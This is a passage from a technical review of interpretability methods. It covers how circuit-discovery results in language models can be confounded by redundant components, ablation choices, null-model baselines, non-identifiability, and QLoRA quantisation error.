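Changing only one feature is difficult even with short sentences. The paper's example of a purely grammatical change, from "John gave a drink to Mary" to "John was given a drink by Mary", also changes the giver from John to Mary. If the circuits differed, the cause could be the grammar or the reversed roles.

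### Different edges that do the same work

Two circuits can share few edges even though the model computes the answer in the same way. Suppose heads H and K both copy the right name to the output, and either is nearly sufficient alone. ACDC tests edges one at a time. If it tests H's edge first, it discards that edge because K still copies the name, and then it has to keep K's edge. On slightly different prompts, removing H's edge might change the output by slightly more than the threshold, so ACDC would keep it and discard K's. The two circuits would share neither edge, but each would work on both sets of prompts.

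Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, looked for this by varying how common the words in a prompt were while keeping the task and format the same. The model reads five words, a target word, ten other words and the first five again, then has to continue with the target. The words came from one of four frequency bands or from a mixed control set. The researchers ran ACDC three times for each of these five conditions in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

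| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy, own band | Accuracy, other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Pythia-1b | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

In the largest model, circuits from different word-frequency bands shared only a little over half their edges, but they worked almost as well on other bands as on their own. Circuits from two runs on the same band differed nearly as much as circuits from different bands, so most of the difference did not come from word frequency.

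Bayat Makou and colleagues would conclude that two bands use different mechanisms if each band's circuit failed on the other's prompts, some edges were necessary for only one band, and the bands' internal activations were not interchangeable. They found no reliable evidence of different mechanisms. In the four larger models, the edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions were enough to achieve nearly all of the complete circuits' accuracy.

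Their main measure compares how much a band's additional edges improve accuracy on other bands with how much they improve it on their own band. The improvement on other bands was 81% to 97% as large. They describe the additional edges as found in only one condition, but in all five models the improvement equals the entire accuracy gap between the edges common to every condition and the complete circuit. The test may therefore have added all the remaining edges, which would make it a comparison of complete circuits. That would still be a useful test of transfer.

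In Pythia-1.4b, circuits from rarer words reached 92.1% accuracy when used on common words, while circuits from common words reached only 71.7% on rarer ones. The circuits from rarer words were larger, so they contained more of the other circuits' edges.

The researchers checked that their tests could detect two real mechanisms by training small transformers on a task with two rules. After one cue, the model had to copy a word from the prompt; after another, it had to look up the answer in a memorised table. In six models, ablation confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and table lookup on MLP blocks. Circuits for the two rules had an index of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated runs on the same rule. The additional edges for one rule did not help with the other (the transfer ratio was −6%).

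This control makes the negative result for word frequency more convincing, but it doesn't resolve the question about templates. Bayat Makou and colleagues also tested subject-verb agreement and found transfer ratios of 94% to 99%, but they changed the nouns within a single sentence pattern. Wu and colleagues found their split between different patterns, and the overlap between their two groups was close to zero, compared with a lowest average of 0.37 in the frequency study. Redundant edges could explain part of such a difference, but a nearly complete separation is harder to explain this way.

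### Components that every task needs

If two templates both depend on the first MLP block but unrelated tasks do too, the overlap is weak evidence that the templates share a mechanism.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured both kinds of sharing in five models and six tasks, including addition, IOI and science questions. They found a circuit $C_i$ for each of 1,000 prompts per task by taking the top 10% of components. The task circuit $S$ contains every component that appears in at least half of these circuits. Their consistency measure is the average share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task circuit:

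$$\text{reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}.$$

The specificity gap is how much accuracy on a task falls when the task's own circuit is ablated, minus how much it falls on average when another task's circuit is ablated. If ablating the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 60 points, and ablating each of the other five circuits lowers it by 55 on average, the gap is 5 points. Li and Subramani used two attribution methods, EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP), and repeated the analysis with individual MLP neurons.

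| Parts and method | Median reuse | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| MLP neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| MLP neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks were consistent across prompts for the same task, but hardly specific to that task. Neuron circuits were task-specific, but few neurons recurred across prompts. On most tasks, ablating the neurons that did recur hurt performance much more than ablating the same number of random neurons. IOI was an exception, where ablating the neuron circuit didn't change accuracy.

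The size of the units explains part of this contrast. Gemma 2 2B has 208 attention heads and 26 MLP blocks, so a circuit with 10% of these components has about 23. More than 90% of the components in the Gemma task circuits found with EAP-IG were MLP blocks. If all 23 were MLP blocks, any two circuits would share at least 20 of them regardless of task, so high reuse and low specificity are almost unavoidable. In Llama-3.2-3B, MLP blocks also made up 14 of the 17 components common to all six tasks.

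The circuits also depended more on the method than on the task. Circuits of heads and MLP blocks that the two methods found for the same task had an average index of 0.23, compared with 0.56 for EAP-IG circuits for different tasks.

A claim that two templates share a mechanism therefore needs a comparison with other tasks. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) includes this comparison and identifies a set of attention heads for each task. On average, 73% of these heads are the same under two prompting styles. Unrelated tasks often use different heads, and the shared heads produce the same outputs under both styles. Together, these findings are better evidence of a common mechanism than the 73% overlap alone, but they cover only these heads, not the edges that feed them.

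### A small error divided by a smaller change

Testing one template's circuit on another template's prompts can show whether the two templates' circuits perform the same function, but the usual faithfulness score can make a circuit appear to fail when it transfers well. The score measures error relative to the change in the full model's output, so an error of 0.2 is 5% of a change of 4 but 200% of a change of 0.1. As described earlier, extreme scores on single prompts are often harmless because the full model's output hardly changes on those prompts. If a model responds weakly to every prompt in one template, circuits from other templates may appear to fail there even when their actual errors are small.

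Wu and colleagues also investigated why circuits score worse on such prompts. The most important edges accounted for most of the increase in response between weak-response and strong-response prompts, while the contributions of minor edges changed much less. The minor edges that a circuit omits therefore make up a larger share of the total when the response is weak. This pattern generally held across the templates of all three tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M.

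A small circuit may score well on one prompt because its output happens to match the full model's, and adding useful edges can then make the score worse. Wu and colleagues therefore also report the worst score among all tested circuits of a given size or larger.

Dividing by a small number does not explain every failure. In the exchange between two agreement sentences described earlier, even before any division, the sentence's own circuit missed the full model's margin by 0.05 and the borrowed circuit by 0.34.

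Wu and colleagues conclude that the borrowed circuit pushed the output in the wrong direction, but it may have had no effect. A circuit with no effect would give the same margin as the corrupted prompt. That margin is probably negative, because the corrupted prompt calls for the opposite verb form. The researchers don't report it, and the borrowed circuit's margin of −0.22 could be close to it.

### Exchanging circuits between templates

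A better test would exchange circuits between whole templates. The researcher would find one circuit for each of two templates, with equal numbers of edges so that neither has an advantage from its size, then test how well each circuit reproduces the model's behaviour on new prompts from both templates. The researcher would report the actual error as well as faithfulness, pooled over prompts so that weak responses don't dominate.

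Two more circuits make the results easier to interpret. A second circuit from B, found on different prompts, shows how well any circuit can be expected to do on B. A circuit of the same size from an unrelated task shows how much of the behaviour general-purpose components can reproduce.

Suppose the second B circuit has a faithfulness of 0.90 on B and the unrelated circuit has 0.20. If the A circuit scores 0.87, it probably contains the same mechanism, even if it shares few edges with the B circuits. If it scores 0.25, it lacks something that B needs. But if the unrelated circuit had scored 0.85 instead of 0.20, the exchange couldn't distinguish between the two explanations.

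During the test, only the selected edges should carry clean activations. Some researchers instead keep every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected edge. When Bayat Makou and colleagues did this with the edges common to all five conditions, accuracy rose by 22 to 85 percentage points. With so many extra edges, two different circuits could both appear to work.

Even a successful exchange doesn't prove that the mechanisms are identical, because the same edge can carry different information. In the IOI circuit, Franco and colleagues found that one name-mover head receives very different signals at the same token depending on which name comes first. The cosine similarity between the signals is negative. A circuit that includes this head and its inputs could work on both kinds of sentence without revealing the difference.

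Exchanging activations between prompts can reveal whether two templates encode information differently. The researcher copies the signal at one edge from a prompt in template A into a prompt in template B, and checks whether the answer changes as it would if the signal came from another template B prompt. If signals from B change the answer as expected but signals from A consistently do not, the templates encode the information differently at that edge.

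The layer matters in such a test. Bayat Makou and colleagues copied residual-stream activations between frequency bands at the position where the model predicts the next word. In the four larger models, the output followed the copied activation at least 94% of the time. But these results come from late layers, such as layer 11 of 12 in Pythia-160m, where the stream probably already contains the answer. They show that the bands represent the answer in the same way, but the model could still compute it differently in each band. Copying activations at earlier positions, before the answer has formed, would be a stronger test.

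Most of the evidence on templates still consists of differences in edges and signals. The exchange that Wu and colleagues describe involves only one pair of sentences, so it is unclear whether their two groups of agreement templates use two mechanisms or reach the same one by different routes.

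## Tests of whether a circuit is an artefact of the method

A reported circuit can reflect the search method more than the model, even when the researcher studies an unquantised model, leaves every parameter free during training and uses thousands of varied prompts. A method that searches thousands of combinations of components may find some that score well in any network, including one that has learned nothing. To check for this, the researcher can run the same analysis on a network that can't contain the mechanism.

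### A dead salmon and an untrained BERT

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using a standard analysis of the time, they found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs. The analysis tested many small regions without correcting for the fact that some would pass by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a demonstration with BERT, an early language model, with all its weights replaced by random numbers. The network processed 300 sentences from film reviews. Some of its internal activity correlated significantly (at the 5% level) with whether a review was positive or negative, and a probe trained on its activations predicted the sentiment with some success.

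Correcting for the number of comparisons should remove the correlations. The probe's success is harder to deal with because it isn't due to chance. A random network still turns different words into different vectors, so a probe can learn which words tend to appear in negative reviews. In a larger test with 1,000 sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did far better than guessing. But none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomly reinitialised copies, although the later layers came closer.

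The trained network may still contain information about sentiment. If a probe scored 80% on a trained network and 75% on random ones, and guessing scored 50%, only 5 of the probe's 30 points above chance would be evidence of something the network had learned.

### What different null models rule out

A random network is one kind of null model, a system known to lack the claimed mechanism. Other null models remove less than full randomisation does, and each tests a different explanation.

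| Null model | Explanation ruled out if the real result is clearly better |
|---|---|
| All weights random | The architecture and the method produce the result without any training |
| Random layers, trained word embeddings | The information was already in the embeddings |
| One block reinitialised | The result does not depend on what that block learned |
| Activations rotated at random | Any set of axes would look as meaningful as the model's own neurons |
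| Labels shuffled | The method is flexible enough to fit any labels |

The second null matters when testing the claim that language models build a map of the world. In Pythia-160m, a probe could predict the coordinates of places from the embeddings of their names alone, with an $R^2$ of about 0.45. Passing the embeddings through random layers lowered this to about 0.38. The last layers of the trained model did significantly better than the random ones, so the model had learned something about location beyond what was in its embeddings, but comparing the trained layers with guessing would have greatly overstated how much it had learned.

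A null that suits one method may not suit another. A random rotation mixes the neurons but keeps all the information, and a linear probe can undo it. Rotation is therefore a useful test for claims about particular neurons but not for ordinary probes.

To turn the comparison into a p-value, the researcher runs the whole method on $B$ null models, including any search and cut-off, and counts how many score at least as well as the real one:

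$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of nulls at least as good}}{B + 1}.$$

The added 1 counts the real result as one of the possible outcomes, so the p-value cannot be zero. The smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048, with 20 null models and about 0.01 with 100.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the formula to probes but not to circuits. The usual faithfulness score would be unreliable for circuits in a random network. Such a network does not do IOI, so its logit difference hardly changes between the clean and corrupted prompts, and the score would divide by a number close to zero. The accuracy of the best circuit found in each network would be a safer measure. Scoring higher than random networks shows that training matters to the result, but the wrong circuit could also do this.

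### Random circuits in a jet classifier

Another baseline keeps the trained network and randomises the circuit, as the random parameter groups did for fine-tuning. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Rai and Ganguly, 2026) applies it to a small transformer that classifies jets, the sprays of particles that colliders produce. The model has to distinguish top-quark jets from those produced by lighter quarks and gluons.

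They set each of its 16 attention heads to zero in turn and chose the six with the largest effects. With the other ten heads set to zero, these six reached an AUC of 0.953, compared with 0.979 for the full model. They then tried 200 random sets of six heads, and 8 did at least as well. The formula gives

$$p = \frac{1 + 8}{200 + 1} \approx 0.045.$$

Six heads picked at random would rarely do as well as the chosen six, which is evidence that the selection found something useful, but not that these six heads are *the* circuit. If 4% of the 8,008 possible sets of six heads from 16 do as well as the claimed circuit, there are about 320 alternatives. Rai and Ganguly conclude that the circuit is not uniquely good and that the model is somewhat redundant.

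The p-value is also uncertain. With 8 successes in 200 draws, the true share is plausibly between about 2% and 8%, so another 200 draws might give a p-value above 0.05. Testing all 8,008 sets would give the exact p-value.

The baseline is also lenient, because 10 in 16 random sets leave out an early head that reached an AUC of about 0.87 alone, the same as the average random set of six. A stricter test would include that head in every random circuit and vary only the other five. If the claimed circuit still did better than most, that would be evidence that the choice of the other heads matters too.

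Rai and Ganguly also defend their circuit by arguing that it makes sense: an early head supplies the signal, others relay it and a late head reads it out. Those roles come partly from patching scores. Corrupting the jets barely changed the model's average output, so the scores have a denominator of only −0.068, which makes them unstable. The scores kept the same signs under a second kind of corruption, which is somewhat reassuring, but the denominator there was even closer to zero.

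### Small circuits that the model may not use

The risk of an artefact grows when a method optimises the circuit directly. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. To find the circuit for a task, they trained a mask that switches individual nodes, such as neurons and attention channels, on or off. The training rewarded good task performance and a small number of nodes. The mask fixes nodes outside the circuit at their average activation.

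The circuits in the sparse models are unusually easy to read. The one that closes a string with the correct quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 edges. At equal performance, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models.

A later forum analysis repeated the approach on models trained on simple stories. It mostly reproduced the finding that sparse models have smaller circuits, but also found reasons to doubt that the circuits reflect what the models do.

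A nonsense task shows most clearly that a circuit's good performance doesn't prove that the model has a behaviour, let alone that the model produces it the way the circuit does. The model normally continues a sentence such as "when Rita went home," with "she", and a circuit of about 10 nodes could do this. The experimenter then changed the right answers to "when" for female names and "is" for male ones. Pruning produced a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the new answers more than 95% of the time, although the model had never learned to do so.

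In another test, the model had to continue sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Rita urged" with "him". During pruning, the two people always had different genders, so a circuit could find the pronoun correctly by matching the first person's gender or use the shortcut of choosing the opposite of the second person's. On new sentences about two people of the same gender, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81, so it can't have relied on the shortcut alone. But many of the 77 successful pruning runs found a circuit that gave the right pronoun a probability close to zero on these sentences.

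Some circuits also used a different mechanism from the full model. In one, an attention head attended mainly to the name in the full model, but evenly to all tokens after pruning. The pruned version still worked because the remaining nodes responded only to names.

Normalisation may be part of the problem. Removing most nodes shrinks the residual stream, so the last normalisation step scales it up more and turns a weak push towards the right answer into a strong one. When the experimenter fixed the scaling at its original values, the circuits had to be much larger. Fixing the scaling improved their performance on same-gender sentences in one model but worsened it in another, so it is not a complete remedy.

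These results don't directly apply to the published circuits. The forum experiments used other models and tasks, and mostly set the removed nodes to zero because this gave smaller circuits. The experimenter acknowledges that setting them to their average values might have given more faithful circuits.

The original paper also has evidence other than the circuit's good performance. When Gao and colleagues deleted only the circuit's nodes from the full network, task performance fell sharply. The nonsense circuit could not pass this test, because the full model does not do the nonsense task.

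Gao and colleagues used one circuit to predict a mistake. To decide whether to close a nested list with one bracket or two, the circuit averages a signal for open brackets over all the previous tokens. A very long list should therefore dilute the signal, and the full, unpruned model did start closing long nested lists with too few brackets. This is strong evidence because the pruning had not optimised for this prediction and the error occurred in the full model. Gao and colleagues still concede that replacing nodes' activations with their averages is an imperfect test of faithfulness. They think some form of causal scrubbing is necessary, which swaps activations between inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent and checks that the output stays the same.

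As another safeguard, a comment on the forum analysis suggests removing random or deliberately unfavourable subsets of the nodes outside the circuit instead of all of them at once. If two of these nodes have large but opposite effects, removing both may leave the output unchanged and make the circuit look complete. Removing only one would show that the circuit is incomplete.

### When zero and average activations disagree

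The choice between zeros and averages can also decide which head appears to matter. In another forum experiment, the experimenter looked for the source of a sparse-autoencoder feature in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The feature responds when a word or phrase occurs for the second time. The table shows how the feature's activation changed when the experimenter ablated one head at a time on 2,000 sequences, each containing a repetition.

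| Head in layer 12 | Set to zero | Set to its average |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 2 | about 0% | +14% |

Head 3 looks like the main source of the feature under zero ablation, but under mean ablation head 2 has the largest effect, and removing it strengthens the feature.

One possible reason is that setting a head to zero removes both its average contribution and its variation from input to input. Suppose a head always adds between 1.9 and 2.1 to the feature. Setting it to zero lowers the feature by about 2, while setting it to its average changes the feature by at most 0.1. The feature does depend on the head, as the zero result shows, but a nearly constant contribution can't explain why the feature responds to some words and not others.

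The experimenter's conclusion that the apparent one-head circuit had disappeared may be too strong, because the averages used in the ablation came from the same sequences, all of which contain a repetition. If head 3 outputs the same "this is a repeat" signal in every sequence, its average output at the repeated word still contains that signal, so replacing the head's output with the average removes nothing relevant. Averaging over sequences without repetitions, much as the IOI study did, would be a better test.

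Disagreement isn't inevitable. A different feature, which responds to parallel phrasing, fell by about 30% with both methods when the experimenter ablated head 6.

### Sufficiency, necessity and new prompts

Three questions about a circuit are easy to confuse:

- **Sufficiency:** does the behaviour survive if only the circuit works normally?
- **Necessity:** does the behaviour disappear if the circuit is ablated and everything else works normally?
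- **Held-out behaviour:** does the same circuit give the model's answers on prompts that played no part in finding it?

A circuit can pass one test and fail another. If an early MLP block prepares every word for the rest of the network, ablating it destroys almost any behaviour, but the block can't do much alone, so it is necessary but not sufficient. The name-mover heads in the IOI circuit fail the necessity test because backup heads take over when these are ablated. The pruned circuits that learned the gender shortcut were sufficient on the sentences used for pruning but failed on new ones.

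A circuit that scores higher on the usual faithfulness measure can also do worse on held-out prompts. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of circuits of equal size on four tasks, including IOI, in pretrained models and on ten small models built to carry out a known computation. They measured faithfulness on 100 prompts by how closely a circuit's output probabilities matched the model's. On another 100 prompts, they measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the model. For greater-than, they counted any correct year. The table gives the share of pairs in which the more faithful circuit did worse on the new prompts, for circuits from four discovery methods.

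| Replacement for signals outside the circuit | Pretrained models | Known computations |
|---|---|---|
| Activations from another prompt | 18.0% | 8.7% |
| Averages | 27.6% | 12.0% |
| Zeros | 41.2% | 28.9% |

The differences behind the first row were small in the pretrained models, where the wrongly preferred circuits were on average only 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points worse, depending on the discovery method. Each point corresponds to one of the 100 test prompts, so many of these pairs were nearly tied. The other rows mix two effects, because the test on new prompts always used activations from another prompt. The circuit that does best with zeros may not be the one that does best with real activations.

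Some errors, however, were far too large to be noise. Geng and colleagues also altered the known circuits by swapping some of their edges for others. In one model, scoring with zeros ranked the worse circuit higher in 71.7% of comparisons between the known circuit and an altered one, and the circuits wrongly ranked higher were on average 61 points worse. With activations from another prompt instead of zeros, the error rate was 1.1%.

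Geng and colleagues attribute the errors to replacing the signals that a circuit's components normally receive from the rest of the model, which changes what those components compute. They tested this by restoring some of the original signals from outside the circuits in 100 pairs with a persistent error. In 96 pairs, the better circuit then ranked higher on faithfulness, including on new prompts. In 60 of those, restoring about 5% of the tested groups of connections was enough.

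The restored signals may contain part of the answer, and the search tried up to 50 combinations per pair. The number 96 would be easier to interpret if we also knew what share of correct rankings the same search can reverse.

Held-out behaviour alone cannot identify the correct circuit. In one of the models with a known computation, the known circuit gave the model's answer 97.8% of the time, while equally large circuits found with EAP-IG did so 100% of the time. The discovered circuits would therefore rank higher on behaviour, even though the known circuit contains the computation built into the model. Geng and colleagues also note that matching the model's answers does not establish that a circuit is the actual mechanism.

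### An audit checklist and its gaps

There are many possible tests, so it is easy to leave one out. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the field develop shared guidelines, and includes a trial checklist for claims about minimal circuits. A language model reads the written explanation and marks whether it contains evidence for each of the ten items.

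The explanation has to claim a small circuit and show that it is small, sufficient and necessary. It also needs held-out data, examples that are not hand-picked, causal interventions and a comparison with null models. Finally, it has to be stable across random seeds and across arbitrary pruning choices, such as the order in which a method tests the edges. In a trial on a toy explanation of IOI, the tool marked the two stability items as missing and the other eight items as satisfied.

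Neither the list nor the ten steps that Lan and colleagues give for auditing activation patching cover the precision of the weights or frozen parameters. The ten steps include stating the model version, which might reveal that a study used a 4-bit build, but they don't include repeating the measurement at full precision. A study of an NF4 model with adapters only on its attention matrices could therefore satisfy every item. Another of the proposed guidelines does cover the choice of prompts, recommending tests on several templates, datasets and seeds.

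The tool also checks only whether an explanation presents evidence, not whether the evidence is good. The jet-classifier study could get credit for its random baseline even though a stricter baseline might give a different result. Lan and colleagues warn that passing an audit makes a finding more credible but does not guarantee it is right.

### Several circuits that pass the same tests

Even perfect measurements may not single out one circuit. Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable if several values fit the available data equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. An input $X$ is 0 or 1, two components $A$ and $B$ each copy it, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. If a researcher keeps only $A$ and sets $B$ to zero, the output is still right for every input. The same is true if they keep only $B$ and set $A$ to zero. Preferring the smallest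 circuit doesn't help, because both circuits have one component and the two components have identical roles in the network.

A necessity test resolves this case. Ablating $A$ or $B$ alone leaves the output unchanged, but ablating both breaks it. Only the circuit with both components passes the sufficiency and necessity tests.

That combination also fails on a slightly different network. Suppose three components $A$, $B$ and $C$ each copy the input, and the output is 1 if at least two of them are 1.

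| Circuit | Output with only the circuit kept | Output with only the circuit ablated | Can it be smaller? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ and $B$ | Always right | Always 0 | No |
| $A$ and $C$ | Always right | Always 0 | No |
| $B$ and $C$ | Always right | Always 0 | No |

All three circuits are sufficient, necessary and as small as possible, and they will work on any new input, so more data of the same kind can't distinguish them. A bootstrap that always returned $A$ and $B$ would show only that the method breaks ties consistently.

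Other interventions can show that all three circuits are incomplete. If the input is 1 and the researcher sets only $A$ to 0, the real output stays at 1 because $B$ and $C$ are both still 1, but the circuit with only $A$ and $B$ predicts 0. The corresponding interventions on $B$ and $C$ rule out the other two circuits, which leaves the circuit with all three components.

The interventions to try are obvious in a network this small, but in a language model, backup components may be active only on some prompts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will expose them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites exhaustive searches in toy models that found many incompatible circuits even after selecting for faithfulness and small size.

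Even if a network implements one particular algorithm, a researcher needs evidence that distinguishes it from the alternatives. Patching a single head establishes the effect of that patch, but leaves it ambiguous whether the mechanism is located in that head. If several circuits pass every test, an accurate report lists all of them and the components they share.

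## How the three choices interact, and a design that separates them

A study can combine all three shortcuts, and their effects may not simply add up. QLoRA, a common way to fine-tune a large model on one graphics card, combines two of them. It rounds the model's weights to 4 bits, freezes them and trains 16-bit LoRA adapters on top. A researcher who then analyses the fine-tuned model on one prompt has used all three.

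### An adapter that also offsets rounding error

Because a LoRA adapter starts at zero, QLoRA training begins from $W + E$, the weights plus their rounding error, instead of from $W$. *LoftQ* (2023) notes that these are no longer the pretrained weights, and *QERA* (2024) describes the error as a shift in the starting point of fine-tuning. After training, the layer computes with

$$W + E + BA.$$

*Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) explains that the gradient reaches the adapter through the rounded weights. If rounding has made the model worse at predicting the training text, the adapter can therefore reduce the loss by offsetting $E$ as well as by learning the task. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) describes QLoRA's updates as doing both at once. According to *OneComp* (2026), an adapter can compensate for some rounding error even when the training data hardly differ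 from the pretraining data.

Suppose a weight of 0.31 rounds to 0.28, and the task needs it to be 0.41:

| Training | Adapter | Trained weight | Trained weight minus 16-bit original | Weight after moving the adapter to the 16-bit base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the 16-bit base | +0.10 | 0.41 | +0.10 | 0.41 |
| On the 4-bit base, error fully offset | +0.13 | 0.41 | +0.10 | 0.44 |
| On the 4-bit base, error not offset | +0.10 | 0.38 | +0.07 | 0.41 |

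The task requires a change of 0.10. If the adapter has offset the quantisation error, measuring the adapter alone gives a change larger than 0.10. If it hasn't, comparing the adapted model with the 16-bit original gives a change smaller than 0.10. A researcher who doesn't know which happened can't tell which measurement to trust.

Work on initialisation shows that adapters can offset rounding error. Lawton, Padmakumar and colleagues (2024), in *QuAILoRA*, fitted each adapter to the error before any task training, by minimising

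$$\tfrac12\,\big\lVert \big(W - (Q + AB^\top)\big)X \big\rVert^2,$$

where $Q$ is the rounded matrix, $AB^\top$ is the adapter in their notation and $X$ holds activations from sample texts. After fine-tuning on one instruction dataset, perplexity averaged 7.02 for ordinary 4-bit QLoRA, 6.94 with the fitted start and 6.87 for 8-bit QLoRA. Across seven models and four datasets, the fitted start closed 75% of the gap between 4 and 8 bits on average. That figure is somewhat generous, because they capped each model's share at 100% and left out a model that did worse at 8 bits than at 4.

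The same results suggest that ordinary QLoRA training leaves much of the error in place. If it had already removed all the error an adapter can remove, the fitted start would not have helped. Raising the adapter's rank made little difference with the ordinary start but improved results with the fitted one. Lawton and colleagues had no 16-bit comparison, so their data don't show how much of a typical QLoRA adapter offsets rounding and how much serves the task.

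Low rank also limits how much rounding error an adapter can offset. If the error in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix were random noise, the best rank-64 adapter would remove only about 6% of the error's squared norm. An adapter can do better by correcting the error only in the directions that real activations use. This may be why Lawton and colleagues saw no benefit when they fitted the weights without using the activations.

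In the factual-recall study, rounding the MLP weights did more damage than rounding the query and key matrices. If a researcher puts adapters only on attention and freezes the other weights, only those adapters can compensate for damage in the MLP blocks. Some of what looks like task learning in attention could then be compensation for errors elsewhere, though nobody seems to have tested this.

Training an adapter on text sampled from the 16-bit model can help test whether a change attributed to the task comes from rounding. On average, the 16-bit model has nothing to learn from its own samples, so an adapter on the 4-bit base would mostly learn to offset rounding. Training a second adapter on the 16-bit base with the same text would show how much of the change is overfitting. If the head that supposedly learned the task also changes in the 4-bit run but not in the 16-bit one, rounding is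 a likely explanation.

The initialisation affects ablation too. LoftQ chooses the rounded weights and the adapter together so that their sum approximates $W$, which makes the adapter non-zero before training. Setting it to zero after training removes this correction for rounding error as well as what the adapter learned from the task, so the right baseline is the adapter's starting value.

### Moving or merging the adapter

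Moving a QLoRA adapter to the original 16-bit model changes every adapted weight by $-E$. This removes the rounding error, but any correction the adapter has learned for that error now pushes the weights too far, as in the second row of the example. The move could therefore make the model better or worse. Either way, the adapter was not trained with these base weights, so a circuit found in the resulting model may differ from the circuit in the model that learned the task.

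Ye, Tang and Ngai (2025) give some evidence in *On-the-Fly Adaptation to Quantization* that adapters depend on the precision of their base model. They trained one adapter to work across settings from 2.5 to 4 bits, and its accuracy on a sentiment task was far below that of adapters trained separately for each setting. The result is weaker evidence about moving from 4 bits to 16, because rounding error matters most at very low bit widths, as *CLoQ* (2025) notes.

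The safest choice is to analyse the adapter on the base it was trained with. Pavlyshenko and Pavlyshenko (2026), in *QLoRA Fine-Tuning of Ministral LLM for Sequence-to-Function Protein Annotation*, did this when testing their model, so that the frozen weights were bit-identical to those used in training. If an analysis tool needs 16-bit matrices, the researcher can convert the rounded weights first and then merge the adapter, the order recommended in a Hugging Face forum thread, *Do I need to dequantization before merging the qlora*. The converted matrices still hold the rounded values, so they differ from the original model's.

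Merging the adapter into the 4-bit weights is riskier because it requires rounding again. If neighbouring levels are 0.1 apart and the adapter adds 0.03 to a weight that sits exactly on a level, the new rounding removes the change. In *Scale-QLoRA* (2026), a simple merge of this kind lowered accuracy from 93.6% to 54.5%. The paper's method changes only the stored scales, and its accuracy was 93.1% both before and after merging.

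Reinforcement learning can mix precisions during training, because one copy of the model generates the answers while another computes the gradients. *EpiLoRA* (2026) notes that a bf16 trainer paired with an 8-bit generator computes gradients for a slightly different model from the one that generated the answers. Its trainer uses the generator's 8-bit weights, which removes the part of the mismatch that comes from the weights.

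### A quantised model that seemed better than the original

A prompt mismatch can look like an effect of quantisation. In *Where Post-Training Quantization Breaks Text Embedders*, Han (2026) studied models that turn queries and documents into vectors so that a search system can match them. In one experiment, the quantised model ranked documents better than the full-precision model, and its advantage grew with the number of training epochs, as it might if training had created a real mechanism.

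Han later found that the models had been trained on bare queries but tested with a 20-token instruction in front. The mismatch lowered one model's score by 8.84 points and another's by 4.23 on a 100-point ranking scale. Rounding noise partly undid this damage, which gave the quantised version its apparent advantage. Han retracted the result. The advantage grew with training, possibly because an unexpected instruction disturbs a model more the longer it has trained on bare queries, which leaves more damage for the noise to undo.

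More queries with the same instruction would have reproduced the false result. Testing both precisions with and without the instruction would probably have exposed it, because the advantage should disappear once training and testing match. After fine-tuning, the choice of prefix hardly mattered, as long as Han used the same one in training and testing. Han's test software now stores the prefix with each model and won't run without it. Researchers who study circuits run the same risk if they fine-tune a model on chat-formatted text and then patch it on plain sentences.

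### A precision effect that changes sign with the prompt

Even without a mistake, the effect of precision can depend on the prompt. In *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs*, Hu (2026) gave two models 20 order-management tasks in which one tool call fails but an identical retry succeeds. The table gives the 8-bit model's success rate minus the 4-bit model's, in percentage points, on tasks that both could complete when no tool failed.

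| Prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | +20.2 | +8.3 |
| Prose, version 1 | +3.9 | −3.3 |
| Prose, version 2 | +4.4 | −10.0 |
| Numbered rules | +4.2 | −50.0 |
| Terse commands | 0 | +35.0 |

A researcher who tested Qwen with only the numbered rules would conclude that 4-bit weights make it much better at recovering, but with only the terse commands they would conclude the opposite. Both results are statistically significant. The average effect over the five prompts is −4.0 points, which is not close to any of the large effects.

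The prompts differ in content as well as wording. For example, only the original explicitly requires repeated attempts before the model may declare a tool permanently unavailable. The results therefore show that precision interacts with the instructions, but not that it interacts with wording alone. The Qwen comparisons also used ten tasks or fewer per prompt, and the study did not include a 16-bit model.

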